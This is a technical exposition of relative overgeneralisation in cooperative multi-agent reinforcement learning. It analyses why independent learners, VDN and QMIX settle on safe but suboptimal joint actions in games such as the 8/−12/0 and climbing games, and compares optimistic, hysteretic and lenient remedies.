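In the 8/−12/0 game, let q be the probability that the partner plays A. An agent that plays A gets 8 with probability q and −12 otherwise, for an average of 20q − 12. An agent that plays B or C gets −12 with probability q and 0 otherwise, for an average of −12q. A has the higher average only if q > 0.375. A partner that picks among the three actions at random plays A with probability 1/3, slightly below this threshold, so A averages −5.33 while B and C average −4.

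The gap is small, but it widens during learning. In each generation of Wiegand's model, a candidate's new share of its population is its old share multiplied by its average payoff and divided by the population's average payoff. Adding 13 to every entry of the 8/−12/0 game keeps the payoffs positive. If both populations then start with equal shares of A, B and C, the share of A falls from 33 per cent to 30, 24, 15 and 6 over four generations. If both start with 40 per cent A, the share rises instead. The calculation has no sampling error, so more data would not change the result.

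If the partner were always going to play at random, B would be the right choice, since its average payoff of −4 is better than A's −5.33. Each agent's mistake is to treat the other's early random play as permanent. As each agent plays A less often, the other's low estimate of A becomes more accurate.

The same calculation works for any number of actions. Suppose each of two agents has k actions, and the team gets r if both play A, −p if exactly one does, and 0 otherwise. Against a random partner, A averages (r − (k − 1)p)/k and every other action averages −p/k. A is ahead only if

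r > (k − 2)p

With three actions and a penalty of 12, the prize must exceed 12 for A to look better under random play. *Beyond Monotonicity* uses a prize of exactly 12, so all three actions have the same average and an independent learner has no reason to prefer any of them. With ten actions and the same penalty, the prize must exceed 96. Extra agents also make the problem worse. If three agents must all play A to get the 8, and lose 12 when only some of them do, each partner must play A with probability above 0.44 for A to look better.

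With two actions, the condition becomes r > 0, so A always wins. Wei and Luke say more generally that relative overgeneralisation needs at least three actions per agent. For two agents facing random partners, suppose the better equilibrium gives a reward of a, the worse one gives b, and the two mismatched joint actions give c and d. Agent 1 prefers its part in the worse equilibrium only if b + d > a + c, and agent 2 only if b + c > a + d. Adding these gives b > a, a contradiction, so random play cannot lead both agents to prefer the worse equilibrium. An agent can still come to prefer the safe action if its partner is already biased against A, because the threshold in the 8/−12/0 game remains 0.375 without action C.

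Large action sets produce the same trap without any large penalty. *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (Panait, Sullivan and Luke, 2013) uses a game with 1,024 actions per agent, in which the payoffs form a broad hill that peaks at 950 and a narrow one that peaks at 1,050. Against a random partner, the action at the top of the broad hill averages about 877 and the one at the top of the narrow hill about 846. The broad hill is attractive because small mistakes by the partner lower the payoff only slightly there.

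### Other ways for independent learners to fail

A team may settle on a bad joint action for reasons other than relative overgeneralisation. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) distinguish five coordination problems: equally good joint actions that the agents must choose between, teammates whose behaviour changes, random rewards, exploration by teammates, and what they call shadowed equilibria, the closest of the five to relative overgeneralisation. Small tables show how some of these differ. The last two columns give agent 1's average reward for each action when its partner acts at random, and the highest reward each action can bring.

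| Problem | Payoffs (agent 1's row A; row B) | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative overgeneralisation | 8/−12/0 game | A −5.33, B −4 | A 8, B 0 |
| Equally good joint actions | 10, 0; 0, 10 | A 5, B 5 | A 10, B 10 |
| Changing teammate | 0, 1; 1, 8 | A 0.5, B 4.5 | A 1, B 8 |
| Random reward | 10, 0; 0, 14 or 0 | A 5, B 3.5 | A 10, B 14 |

When two joint actions are equally good, independent learners misjudge neither and only have to pick the same one. Claus and Boutilier found that independent learners did this quickly, reaching each of the two in about half of the trials.

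When a teammate's behaviour changes, an agent's value estimates can become badly outdated and still rank its actions correctly. In the third game, B is agent 1's better action whatever the partner does, but B's average payoff rises from 4.5 to 8 as the partner settles on B. In the 8/−12/0 game, by contrast, A looks worse than B when the partner plays at random, even if the partner's behaviour never changes.

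In the last game, the reward when both agents choose B is 14 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 7, and the best joint action is for both to choose A. Ranking the actions by highest reward gives the wrong order here, while ranking them by average reward gives the right one. Matignon and colleagues use a version of the climbing game with the same feature, in which the reward of 7 for both agents choosing B becomes 14 or 0 with equal probability. An independent learner can't distinguish changes in its reward caused by its partner from those caused by chance.

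Matignon and colleagues call an equilibrium *shadowed* by another joint action if the worst result of one agent switching away from the equilibrium is lower than the worst result of one agent switching away from that joint action. In the climbing game, both agents choosing C shadows both choosing A, because one agent switching from C never brings less than 0, while one switching from A can bring −30. The 8/−12/0 game has no shadowed equilibrium, since one agent switching can bring −12 whether both start at A or both start at B. It still produces relative overgeneralisation, because B has a higher average payoff than A against a random partner.

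### Optimistic, hysteretic and lenient learners

An obvious fix is to score each action by the best reward it has brought, which puts A at 8 and B at 0 in the 8/−12/0 game. Lauer and Riedmiller's *Distributed Q-learning* (2000) does this. An agent replaces an action's value with a new result only if the result is higher, so low rewards caused by a partner's bad choices have no effect. Two agents choosing at random both play A one time in nine, so after 50 plays they have a 99.7 per cent chance of having seen the 8. Each agent also keeps its current action until another has a higher value, which stops the agents from switching between equally good joint actions. According to Matignon and colleagues, this method provably finds the best policy when neither rewards nor transitions are random.

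The highest reward an optimistic learner has seen may be luck. In the climbing game with one random entry, the learner values B at 14 and A at 11, so it picks B, and further experience can't correct this choice because it ignores every low reward. The learner may also never update its initial values if they are higher than any real reward.

*Hysteretic Q-learning*, from Matignon and colleagues in 2007, compromises by using two learning rates, a larger one (α) when a result is above the current value and a smaller one (β) when it is below. Against a random partner in the 8/−12/0 game, the value Q of action A settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

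α · ⅓ · (8 − Q) = β · ⅔ · (Q + 12)

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, A's estimate settles at about 4.7 and B's at about −0.6, so the agent prefers A. It would prefer B only if β were more than four-sevenths of α. But with the same rates, the estimate for an action that gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal odds settles at about 12.7, although the average reward is 7. This is higher than the reward of 11 for the best joint action in the climbing game, and it falls below 11 only if β is more than 0.27 of α. The designer must therefore choose β small enough that a partner's mistakes don't make a good action look bad, but large enough that the estimates still reflect low rewards due to chance. Some games may leave little room between these limits.

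*Lenient learning* reduces optimism over time. Panait, Sullivan and Luke reasoned that agents should ignore many low rewards early on, when their teammates are still choosing badly, and fewer as the teammates improve. In their two-hill game, coevolution reached an average reward of 1,047 over 250 runs when it tested each candidate with ten partners for the first five rounds and two after that. The best fixed number of partners reached 1,042, and a single partner reached 960, not far above the top of the broad hill.

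Wei and Luke turned the same idea into a Q-learning method called LMRL2. Each action has a temperature T that starts at 50 and falls by half a per cent each time the agent uses the action. A result at or above the action's current value always updates that value, while a lower result does so with probability 1 − e^(−1/(θT)), where θ controls how lenient the agent is. With θ = 1, this probability rises from about 2 per cent at the start to 39 per cent after some 640 uses, when T has fallen to 2. Exploration also falls with temperature, and once the average temperature drops below 2, the agent always takes its highest-valued action.

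Wei and Luke ran each method 10,000 times on four versions of the 1998 games. The table gives the number of runs in which both agents learned a best joint action.

| Method | Climbing game | Climbing, one random entry | Climbing, all entries random | Penalty game, p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1,661 | 1,820 | 1,763 | 9,997 |
| Distributed | 10,000 | 2,821 | 3,874 | 10,000 |
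| Hysteretic | 10,000 | 7,454 | 2,558 | 10,000 |
| Lenient (LMRL2) | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 | 9,999 |

The random entries have the same averages as the entries in the original game. Distributed and hysteretic learning solved the climbing game every time when its rewards were fixed and did much worse when they were random, as the objection predicts. Lenient learning performed best overall. But Wei and Luke tuned every method separately for each game, and the θ they chose for the climbing game fell from ten million with fixed rewards to 1,000 with one random entry and 10 with all entries random. Someone facing a new task would not know in advance how random its rewards are.

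Matignon and colleagues ran similar tests, with 500 trials per game. Their result for ordinary Q-learning on the climbing game was also similar, with the best joint action found in 16 per cent of trials. On the penalty game with p = 100, however, it succeeded in 97 per cent of trials, although Claus and Boutilier had expected a penalty of that size to make the safe outcome almost certain. Matignon and colleagues had searched for a good schedule for reducing exploration, and they show that changing a single setting of the schedule can turn success into failure. The averages against a random partner show which action learning favours at the start, but not where every run will end.

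Both agents also have to be lenient. When Wei and Luke paired a lenient agent with an ordinary Q-learner at its default settings, the pair found the best joint action of the climbing game in only 27 of 10,000 runs. The ordinary learner gives up on A after a few penalties, and the reward of 11 requires both agents to choose A.

### Optimism in longer tasks

In a task with several steps, luck can also come from the environment's transitions. Wei and Luke built a game in which the first step gives no reward and only changes the odds of reaching a state where the team can get a reward of 10. Both agents choosing A gives a 50 per cent chance, both choosing C gives 40 per cent, and some other joint actions give 30 per cent. A learner that keeps only the best result records 10 for all of these joint actions and can't rank them. Distributed Q-learning found the best policy in 2,272 of 10,000 runs,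 compared with 5,337 for ordinary Q-learning and 7,332 for lenient learning.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimistic Value Instructors for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a result can also look better than expected because the neural network's estimate is wrong. They note that this may happen often before the network fits its data well. Their optimistic learners therefore also learn from worse-than-expected results, but at a reduced rate, much as hysteretic learners do.

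*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents MaxMax Q-learning, which applies optimism to the next state. Agents that learn in isolation do not see their teammates' choices directly, but those choices affect which state comes next. The method samples possible next states, evaluates them and learns from the one with the highest value, which approximates what would follow if the teammates played their parts in the best joint policy. Zhu and colleagues report that it frequently outperformed existing methods in environments prone to relative overgeneralisation. Because it learns from the best of several possible next states, it has the same problem as learners in Wei and Luke's game of telling whether a good next state came from good teammates or from luck.

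Researchers now also apply the term to methods that train a team together. In *Greedy based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2022) say that additive value decomposition methods such as VDN and monotonic ones such as QMIX both suffer from relative overgeneralisation. They attribute it to limits on the joint values these methods can represent, whereas an independent learner goes wrong because it averages over its partner's choices.

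## When the best monotonic fit ranks the wrong action first

QMIX fits one monotonic table to all the payoffs, and the agents play the top entry of that table. An independent learner instead scores each action by its average payoff. Checking whether QMIX's top entry is the best joint action takes a separate calculation, and the result often differs from what the averages suggest.

### Fitting the nearest monotonic table

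Rashid and colleagues set up the calculation in *Weighted QMIX*. Their idealised QMIX gives every joint action equal weight and may use any monotonic function, whether or not a real mixing network could produce it. Each round of learning first computes the usual Q-learning targets and then replaces them with the monotonic table q that has the smallest squared error:

minimise Σ ( Q(a) − q(a) )²

The sum runs over all joint actions a, and Q(a) is the target for each. In a one-step game the targets are the payoffs, so training takes one round. If this idealised learner picks a bad joint action, more exploration, computing time or network capacity would not help, since it already has as much of each as it could use. Real training weights joint actions by how often the agents try them, which changes the fit.

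We can find the best fit by first fixing how each agent ranks its actions. In a table that respects these rankings, the value never falls when an agent switches to an action it ranks higher. Fitting numbers under this kind of constraint is called *isotonic regression*, and it has exactly one solution. *Improved Prediction and Network Estimation Using the Monotone Single Index Multi-variate Autoregressive* (2021), a paper on forecasting several time series together, explains that the solution is unique because the candidates that respect a fixed order form a closed convex set, which contains exactly one point closest to any target.

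Where the payoffs already respect the ranking, the best monotonic fit copies them. Where a cell that should rank higher has the lower payoff, the fit gives both cells their average. If this creates a new violation, the fit averages in more cells until no violations remain. The 4/3 in three cells of the best fit to (2, 1; 1, 8) is the average of 2, 1 and 1.

Jordan, Mühlemann and Ziegel (2019), in *Optimal solutions to the isotonic regression problem*, prove that such pooling is optimal when the values form a single sequence, and they extend the theory to partial orders, which payoff tables require. They also show that the same solution minimises every loss function for which the mean is the best single guess. For a fixed ranking, QMIX would therefore get the same fit with any other loss of this kind as with squared error, but the choice of loss can change which ranking fits best.

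Most of the computation in finding the best monotonic fit goes into comparing the possible orders of rows and columns. For fixed orders, the best fit is efficient to compute because the set of allowed tables is convex, as *Towards Optimal Estimation of Bivariate Isotonic Matrices with Unknown Permutations* (2018) points out. But two agents with three actions each have 3! × 3! = 36 pairs of orders, and with ten actions each they have about 13 trillion. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* finds the fit for a small table by comparing the errors of all the orders.

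Raising the fitted value of the joint action in which every agent takes its own highest-valued action never violates the monotonicity constraint, so the best fit never puts that value below the true payoff. If that joint action is the best one, its fitted value equals its payoff. When the fit ranks the right action first in a state, the value passed back to earlier states is therefore exact.

### Four equally good fits

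The matching game (1, 0; 0, 1) has four equally good fits, one for each pair of rankings. If both agents rank the same action first, the fit has 1 in one cell and 1/3 in the other three. If they rank different actions first, it has 0 in one cell and 2/3 in the other three. Idealised QMIX returns one of the four fits at random. If all four are equally likely, the team gets its reward half the time, which is no better than choosing actions at random.

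Several best fits can exist because the set of all monotonic tables, unlike the set for one ranking, is not convex. For example, the average of the fit with A first and the fit with B first is (2/3, 1/3; 1/3, 2/3), which is not monotonic. Rashid and colleagues conclude that the QMIX update is not a *contraction*, an operation that brings any two value tables closer together. Ordinary Q-learning converges to a single answer because its update is a contraction. In a longer task the ambiguity would spread to earlier states, because their values are learned from the highest fitted value, which is 1 under two of the fits and 2/3 under the other two.

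The fits with 2/3 also contradict the paper's claim that a joint action with the highest fitted value never has a fitted value below its payoff. In these fits, the joint action in which both agents choose A ties for the highest value, 2/3, but its payoff is 1. The claim holds for the joint action in which each agent takes its own favourite action, but not for every joint action that ties with it.

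Raising the reward for both agents choosing A from 1 to 1.1 breaks the tie correctly, in favor of the fit that ranks A first for both agents. Its error stays at 0.67, while the errors of the other fits rise to 0.74 and 0.81.

### The exact fit solves the 8/−12/0 game

In the 8/−12/0 game, suppose both agents rank A first. The fit copies the 8. All the other cells have to lie below it in an order that puts the four −12s above the four 0s, so the eight cells share their average, −6:

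(8, −6, −6; −6, −6, −6; −6, −6, −6)

Each of the eight is off by 6, for a total squared error of 8 × 36 = 288.

Now suppose both agents rank A last. The *safe block*, the four cells in which nobody plays A, keeps its 0s. The 8 should now be the lowest entry, below the four −12s, and the five cells share the average of −8:

(−8, −8, −8; −8, 0, 0; −8, 0, 0)

In a game where two agents each choose A, B or C, they get 8 if both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. One monotonic fit ranks A last for both agents, giving −8 to the five joint actions that include A and 0 to the other four. It is off by 16 on the best joint action and by 4 on four others, so its squared error is 256 + 64 = 320. The fit that keeps A first gives 8 to the best joint action and −6 to the other eight. Its squared error is 8 × 36 = 288, so it is closer when all nine joint actions have equal weight, and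 its agents both choose A and get 8.

The other rankings do no better. B and C have identical payoffs and the agents are interchangeable, so the 36 pairs of rankings reduce to six cases.

| Where the two agents rank A | Squared error |
|---|---|
| First and first | 288 |
| First and last | 315.4 |
| Last and last | 320 |
| Middle and last | 365.3 |
| First and middle | 376.8 |
| Middle and middle | 396.8 |

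Rashid and colleagues present a different table as the fit for this game, with −12 in the five cells where at least one agent chooses A and 0 in the other four. They use it to show that QMIX's fit can give the highest value to the wrong joint action. But this table does not minimize the squared error. Its only wrong entry, the one for both agents choosing A, is 20 too low, so its error is 400, which is larger than in any of the six cases above.

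They argue that the fit cannot raise its estimate for the best joint action without also misjudging several others, and that the errors on those would outweigh the gain. But the estimates for the four −12 entries start with no error. Raising them by a small amount t adds only 4t² to the squared error, while the error on the best joint action falls from 400 to (20 − t)², a reduction of about 40t. The total is smallest at t = 4, which gives the −8 above. A fit that keeps A first has an even lower total error.

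A real mixing network can also represent the correct fit almost exactly, with a single hidden unit. This works if each agent has utility 6.5 for A and −20 for B and C, all the weights are 1, and the final bias is −5. If both agents choose A, the joint value is 13 − 5 = 8. For every other joint action, the sum of utilities is far below zero, so ELU returns about −1 and the joint value is about −6. So when a trained QMIX team settles on the safe block in this game, the cause is the data or the path of training.

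### When the safe block wins

The best monotonic fit can still choose the wrong action, but showing this requires a different table. In this one, two agents have k actions each, and they receive a prize r if both play A, a penalty p if exactly one does, and 0 otherwise. When a fit replaces m cells of one value and z cells of another with their mean, the total squared error is d² · mz/(m + z), where d is the difference between the two values.

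1. If both agents rank A first, the fit pools 2(k − 1) cells of −p with (k − 1)² cells of 0. The error is 2(k − 1)²p²/(k + 1).
2. If both rank A last, it pools the prize with 2(k − 1) cells of −p. The error is 2(k − 1)(r + p)²/(2k − 1).
3. The second error is smaller, and the safe block wins, when

(1 + r/p)² < (k − 1)(2k − 1)/(k + 1)

With three actions the right-hand side is 2.5, so the exact fit ranks the safe block first once r/p is below about 0.58. For a prize of 8, this happens when the penalty exceeds about 13.8, which is not far from the 12 in the 8/−12/0 game. With a penalty of 14, the error is 392 with A first and 387.2 with the safe block first, so the exact fit ranks the wrong action first. Raising the safe block's payoff from 0 to 1 while keeping the penalty at 12 has the same effect, with errors of 338 and 320.

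With two actions the right-hand side is 1, so the best fit never ranks the safe block first, however large the penalty. With ten actions it is about 15.5, and the best fit ranks the safe block first once r/p is below about 2.9. This happens, for example, with a prize of 30 and a penalty of 12, where r/p is 2.5.

The formula compares only two rankings. With three actions, comparing all the rankings confirms that one of these two always has the smallest error. With more actions, the formula still establishes failure below the threshold, because no table that ranks A first for both agents has a smaller error than the first of the two. Above the threshold, a ranking that the formula leaves out might have a smaller error than the one with A first.

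More agents make things worse. If the team gets r when all n agents play A, −p when only some of them do and 0 when none does, the right-hand side becomes

(k − 1)ⁿ (kⁿ − (k − 1)ⁿ)/(kⁿ − 1)

For three agents with three actions, the right-hand side is about 5.8, so the safe block has a lower error than the fit that ranks A first once r/p is below about 1.4. With a prize of 8 and a penalty of 12, the errors are 378.9 for the safe block and 797.5 for the fit that ranks A first. The exact fit therefore ranks the right action first in the familiar game with two agents but not with three. Two-action games avoid this failure for any number of agents, because the right-hand side is again 1.

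*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point* gives a correct two-agent example with the familiar prize and penalty:

(8, −12, −12; −12, 3, 0; −12, 0, 5)

The best fit has −8 in the five cells involving A, 1 in three cells of the safe block, and 5 where both agents choose C, so both agents choose C and get 5. Its mean squared error over the nine cells is 36.22, compared with 45.56 for the best fit that ranks A first, which has 8 in the corner and −5 everywhere else. Replacing zeros in the safe block with payoffs of 3 and 5 raises the total squared error of the fit that ranks the block first by 6 (320 to 326), because that fit can represent most of the variation within the block. It raises the total for the fit that ranks A first by 122 (288 to 410), because that fit has to give every cell in the block the same value. The value that earlier states would learn from is also too low, at 5 instead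 of 8.

Mahajan and colleagues had derived a threshold for another table in 2019. Its version for two agents and three actions is

(R + δ, 0, R; 0, R, R; R, R, R)

Here choosing C always gives a reward of R, and both agents choosing A gives R + δ. Their theorem is that, with equal weights, QMIX misses the extra δ whenever δ is at most R/2. The proof compares one form of fit that ranks C first with one that ranks A first, but neither has the smallest possible error for its top-ranked action. With R = 10 and δ = 0.4, the errors in the proof are 72.1 with C first and 150 with A first. The smallest possible errors are 66.8, with the ranking C, A, B, and 120, with the ranking A, C, B. The theorem still holds, but it understates the failure, which continues until δ is about 0.84R.

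These thresholds all assume that every joint action has equal weight. Exploration shifts them by making some joint actions more common in the data. Rashid and colleagues shift them deliberately in their remedy, which gives less weight to bad joint actions.

### VDN's best fit is a set of averages

VDN has to fit the payoffs with a sum, and this leads to a much simpler answer. In the best sum, the errors in each row must add up to zero, since otherwise raising or lowering that row's utility would reduce the total error. Each row of the fit therefore has the same average as the row of payoffs. But a row's average in the fit is agent 1's utility for the action plus the average of agent 2's utilities, and the second part is the same for every row. Agent 1's utilities therefore differ from each other by exactly as much as the row averages do. The same goes for agent 2 and the columns, and each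 fitted entry is

row average + column average − overall average

An independent learner whose partner plays at random ranks its actions by the same row averages, which put A last in the 8/−12/0 game. In that game, the best sum of per-agent values is −6.2 when both agents choose A, −4.9 when one does and −3.6 when neither does, with a total squared error of 455. VDN's agents therefore avoid A.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, prove a more general result for any number of agents, multi-step tasks, and any data that the agents gather by choosing their actions separately, provided that they try every action and each agent's observation reveals the state. After each round of fitting, an agent's utility for an action is the average target for that action, taken over its teammates' actions in the data, minus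 a baseline that is the same for all the agent's actions. (The solution also allows arbitrary constants that cancel out across the agents.) Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage because it credits each agent with how much better its action did than the average. The same averaging makes a good action look bad when teammates rarely take the actions it depends on. In a one-step game, VDN's agents rank their actions just as independent learners would on the same data. In multi-step tasks the rankings can differ because the two methods use different targets.

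Wan and colleagues derive the formula with the row and column averages for two agents who act at random, as a special case of one for epsilon-greedy behaviour. Their claim that monotonic methods such as QMIX have an identical formula is wrong for the exact fit. For the table (0, 1; 1, 8), the formula gives 6.5 for the best joint action, while a monotonic function can reproduce all four payoffs. In the 8/−12/0 game, the formula has an error of 455, compared with 288 for the best monotonic table, and the formula ranks the actions in the opposite order.

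### Averaging or the constraint

Under equal weights, VDN's failure on these games is relative overgeneralisation in the original sense. QMIX's exact fit fails under a different condition, and it takes a larger penalty to make it fail. The table compares the two methods for a penalty of 12. For two agents, the middle column follows from the rule that r must exceed (k − 2)p.

| Agents and actions | A has the best average if the prize exceeds | Exact monotonic fit rejects A if the prize is below |
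|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, 2 actions | 0 | 0 |
| 2 agents, 3 actions | 12 | 7.0 |
| 2 agents, 5 actions | 36 | 17.4 |
| 2 agents, 10 actions | 96 | 35.3 |
| 3 agents, 3 actions | 36 | 17.0 |

The gap widens because, for two agents, the first threshold grows in proportion to the number of actions and the second only with its square root. With two agents and three actions, VDN and independent learners choose the wrong action when the prize is between 7 and 12, but the exact monotonic fit does not. The 8/−12/0 game is in that range, so its failure under equal weights is caused entirely by averaging and not by the monotonicity constraint. Below a prize of 7, the constraint is enough to cause the failure, because a learner that stored all nine payoffs would choose A and the best monotonic table does not. Averaging would lead to the same wrong choice there, so the two causes are easy to confuse.

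The constraint can also do damage where averaging does none. Let agent 1 have two actions and agent 2 three, with payoffs

(10, 8, 0; 7, 5, 5)

The best joint action is for both agents to choose A, for a payoff of 10. Agent 1's actions average 6 for A and 5.67 for B, and agent 2's A has by far the best average, so independent learners facing random partners prefer the right actions, and so does VDN. The monotonic fit must rank agent 1's actions the same way in every column, but A is better by 3 in two columns and worse by 5 in the third. Ranking A first means averaging 0 and 5 in the third column, for a squared error of 12.5. Ranking B first means averaging 10 with 7 and 8 with 5, for a squared error of 9. The best monotonic fit therefore ranks B first, and the team gets 7.

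The averages favour A because 3 + 3 is more than 5, but the squared errors favour B because 9 + 9 is less than 25. VDN's best additive fit has an error of 21.3 on this table, more than twice that of the monotonic fit, yet its agents still get the reward of 10.

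## How exploration and gradient descent hold a team at the safe action

If all nine joint actions count equally, the best monotonic fit to the 8/−12/0 game has both agents choosing A. In training they count unequally, because the replay buffer mostly contains joint actions the team already prefers. Gradient descent also improves the current fit in small steps. A team that starts out preferring B or C may therefore never reach the better fit.

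### What the team already does decides which errors count

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive the weighting by regrouping the terms of the ordinary QMIX loss. Each update draws a batch of past steps and averages their squared errors, so a joint action that fills a tenth of the batch supplies a tenth of the terms. Suppose the buffer reflects the current behaviour policy, the rule by which the agents act while gathering data, and let π(a) be the probability of joint action a under it. In a one-step game QMIX then minimises

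Σ π(a) ( Q(a) − Q_tot(a) )²

The agents explore separately, so π(a) is the product of their individual probabilities, and one agent deviates alone much more often than both deviate at once. The buffer also holds older data (5,000 episodes in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues), so the actual weights lag somewhat behind the team's current behaviour.

With ε = 0.1 and three actions, an agent plays its greedy action with probability 28/30 and each of the others with probability 1/30. In the 8/−12/0 game, this gives the following expected counts per 900 plays.

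| Joint actions | Payoff | Plays if both favour B | Plays if both favour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 8 | 1 | 784 |
| Exactly one chooses A | −12 | 58 | 112 |
| Neither chooses A | 0 | 841 | 4 |

If both agents favour B, they both choose A and get the payoff of 8 once in 900 plays on average. Agent 1 chooses A while its partner chooses B 28 times as often.

For this team, the fit that ranks A last matches the four zero payoffs exactly and gives the five cells involving A a single value, −11.66. That value is almost 20 too low for the best joint action, but the team plays that action only once in 900 plays, so the weighted error is 0.44. The fit that ranks A first matches the payoff of 8 and gives the other eight cells a single value, −0.77. It is wrong by about 11 on the 58 plays in 900 that incur a penalty, so its weighted error is 8.7. QMIX keeps the fit that ranks A last because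 its error is lower, and the agents continue to avoid A.

A team that favours A also stays there. Ranking A first now gives a loss of 0.62, because the eight pooled cells consist almost entirely of penalties. Ranking A last would average the common 8 with the 112 penalties, giving a loss of 43.6. The two teams play the same game with the same algorithm and exploration rate, and differ only in their starting preferences.

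The general condition depends on one number. Let each agent choose A with probability q, however it divides the rest between B and C. The weighted error is 288q(1 − q)²/(1 + q) with A first for both agents and 800q²(1 − q)/(2 − q) with A last for both. The fit with A first has the smaller error when

8q² + 26q − 9 > 0

which means q above about 0.316, and no other ranking beats both. That is lower than the 0.375 that independent learners and VDN need, and random play, at 0.333, lies between the two.

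Agents that favour B choose A with probability ε/3, so the exact fit moves them to A only while ε is above 0.947. A common schedule lowers ε from 1 to 0.05 over 50,000 steps, which takes it below 0.947 after about 2,800 steps.

### Stable points

*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* turns this kind of calculation into a general test. The greedy joint action affects the loss through parts that gradient descent does not adjust, such as the data weights. Training then produces a new greedy joint action, which changes those parts again. A *stable point* is a joint action that reproduces itself in this loop. The test goes as follows:

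1. Assume that the team's greedy joint action is the one to test, and work out the weights that follow.
2. Find the tables with the smallest weighted error. For QMIX, the paper assumes an ideal learner that always finds the best monotonic fit.
3. Look up which joint action the agents would choose under each of them.
4. If at least one of these tables leads back to the assumed joint action, it is stable. It is *strongly* stable if they all do and *weakly* stable otherwise.

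In the 8/−12/0 game with ε = 0.1, the joint action where both agents choose A is strongly stable. The four joint actions without A are each weakly stable, because the best fit gives all four the value 0 and the agents may break the tie between B and C either way. The agents can drift among these four but do not leave them.

The paper also proves that the joint action with the lowest payoff is never stable if ε is small enough and the payoffs are not all equal. The proof assumes *centralised* epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the whole team either plays its greedy joint action or draws a joint action at random, so all deviations are equally rare. If the worst joint action were stable, its fitted value would be close to its true payoff when ε is small. That fitted value would also be the highest in the table, because the action is greedy, so the fit would underestimate every better joint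 action. A table with that same low value everywhere except at one better joint action, which gets its true payoff, is monotonic and has a smaller error, so the original fit was not the best one.

The theorem rules out only the worst outcomes. In the 8/−12/0 game, a payoff of 0 is better than −12, and the joint actions that earn it are stable. The theorem also does not imply that a team at the worst joint action moves to a better one. Suppose agent 1 favours A and agent 2 favours B, which earns −12. A is bad for agent 1 because agent 2 mostly plays B, and A is best for agent 2 because agent 1 mostly plays A. The best fit therefore makes agent 1 switch away from A and agent 2 switch to it, so the payoff is still −12, and the next round reverses the roles. An ideal learner would alternate forever, but in a real one, whose utilities change gradually, one agent would probably switch before the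 other and the team would end at one of the stable points.

Wan and colleagues described the same loop earlier, in 2022. They drew a transition diagram whose nodes are learned tables, with an arrow from each table to the table its greedy joint action would produce, and called a node that leads back to itself a *self-transition node*. They computed the learned tables with their epsilon-greedy formula, which they wrongly applied to QMIX as well as VDN. The mixer in their derivation is a weighted sum of the utilities plus a bias, which can represent only what VDN can, so their diagram is accurate for VDN but not for ideal QMIX.

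For sums, the experiments match the theory closely. On the table (8, −12, −12; −12, 0, 0; −12, 0, 6) with ε = 0.2, both agents choosing A and both choosing C are self-transition nodes. The formula predicts learned values of 7.40 and 5.75 for these joint actions, and the trained networks gave 7.38 and 5.75. Another test varied ε. At ε = 0.4, about 35 per cent of runs ended at the best joint action and 65 per cent at a worse one, and once ε passed 0.857 only one outcome remained. Comparing average payoffs gives the same threshold for the table above. When the agents favour A, its average payoff falls below that of C once ε exceeds 6/7, or 0.857. The only remaining outcome is then for both agents to choose C, which pays 6 instead of the 8 available from A.

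### Where gradient descent stops

An ideal learner compares all the rankings, but gradient descent only takes small steps that reduce the error. It can stop at a *local minimum*, where every small change increases the error even though a very different table would fit better.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework*, prove that value decomposition has such minima even when the method can represent every possible payoff table. They use a one-step game with a different payoff in every cell and a fixed data set that contains every joint action. The argument takes any joint action, good or bad, and considers all the tables whose highest value lies there:

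1. Exactly one of these tables fits the payoffs best, because they form a convex set.
2. Some setting of the parameters produces this table, with each agent strictly preferring its own part of the joint action.
3. A small change in the parameters does not change any agent's favourite. The new table therefore still has its highest value in the same place, and it cannot fit better than the one before.

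Gradient descent that starts at such a point stays there, whichever joint action the point corresponds to. The theorem concerns methods without QMIX's limits on what they can represent, so as stated it does not apply to QMIX. But the last step also works for monotonic tables. If each agent strictly ranks its actions, a small change in the utilities preserves the ranking, so the best fit under that ranking is a local minimum for a mixer that can produce any monotonic function.

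Suppose all nine joint actions in the 8/−12/0 game have equal weight and agent 1 currently ranks A below B. Before the agent can rank A above B, its utilities for the two actions must be equal at some moment. The fitted rows for A and B are then identical, although the payoffs differ by 20 in one column and by 12 in the other two, so the total squared error is at least 20²/2 + 12²/2 + 12²/2 = 344. The fit with A last has an error of 320 and the fit with A first has an error of 288, both below 344. A learner that only ever reduces its error therefore cannot move between these two fits, and once its error is below 344, each agent's order of A and B is fixed.

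The order of the utilities depends on early training, while the error is still large. A network that starts with nearly equal values for all joint actions and roughly constant mixing slopes behaves much like VDN, which follows the average payoffs. A has the lowest average payoff with a random partner, so the first updates push A down relative to B. Random differences in the initial utilities can outweigh this push, but on average it favours the safe actions. Relative overgeneralisation can therefore lead QMIX to a safe action even on data for which the exact monotonic fit would choose A.

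A result from Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. Their trained QMIX network gave −7.76 to the five joint actions involving A and between 0.01 and 0.04 to the other four. If sampling weights alone had held the team at B with ε = 0.1, the five values would have been near −11.66. The fit that ranks A last gives −7.76 when each agent chooses A about 35 per cent of the time, which is close to random play and above the threshold of 0.316. On such data, the fit that ranks A first has a smaller error, but the network did not find it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to too little sampling of the best joint action. More of that sampling would help, but the values fit a local minimum better in this run.

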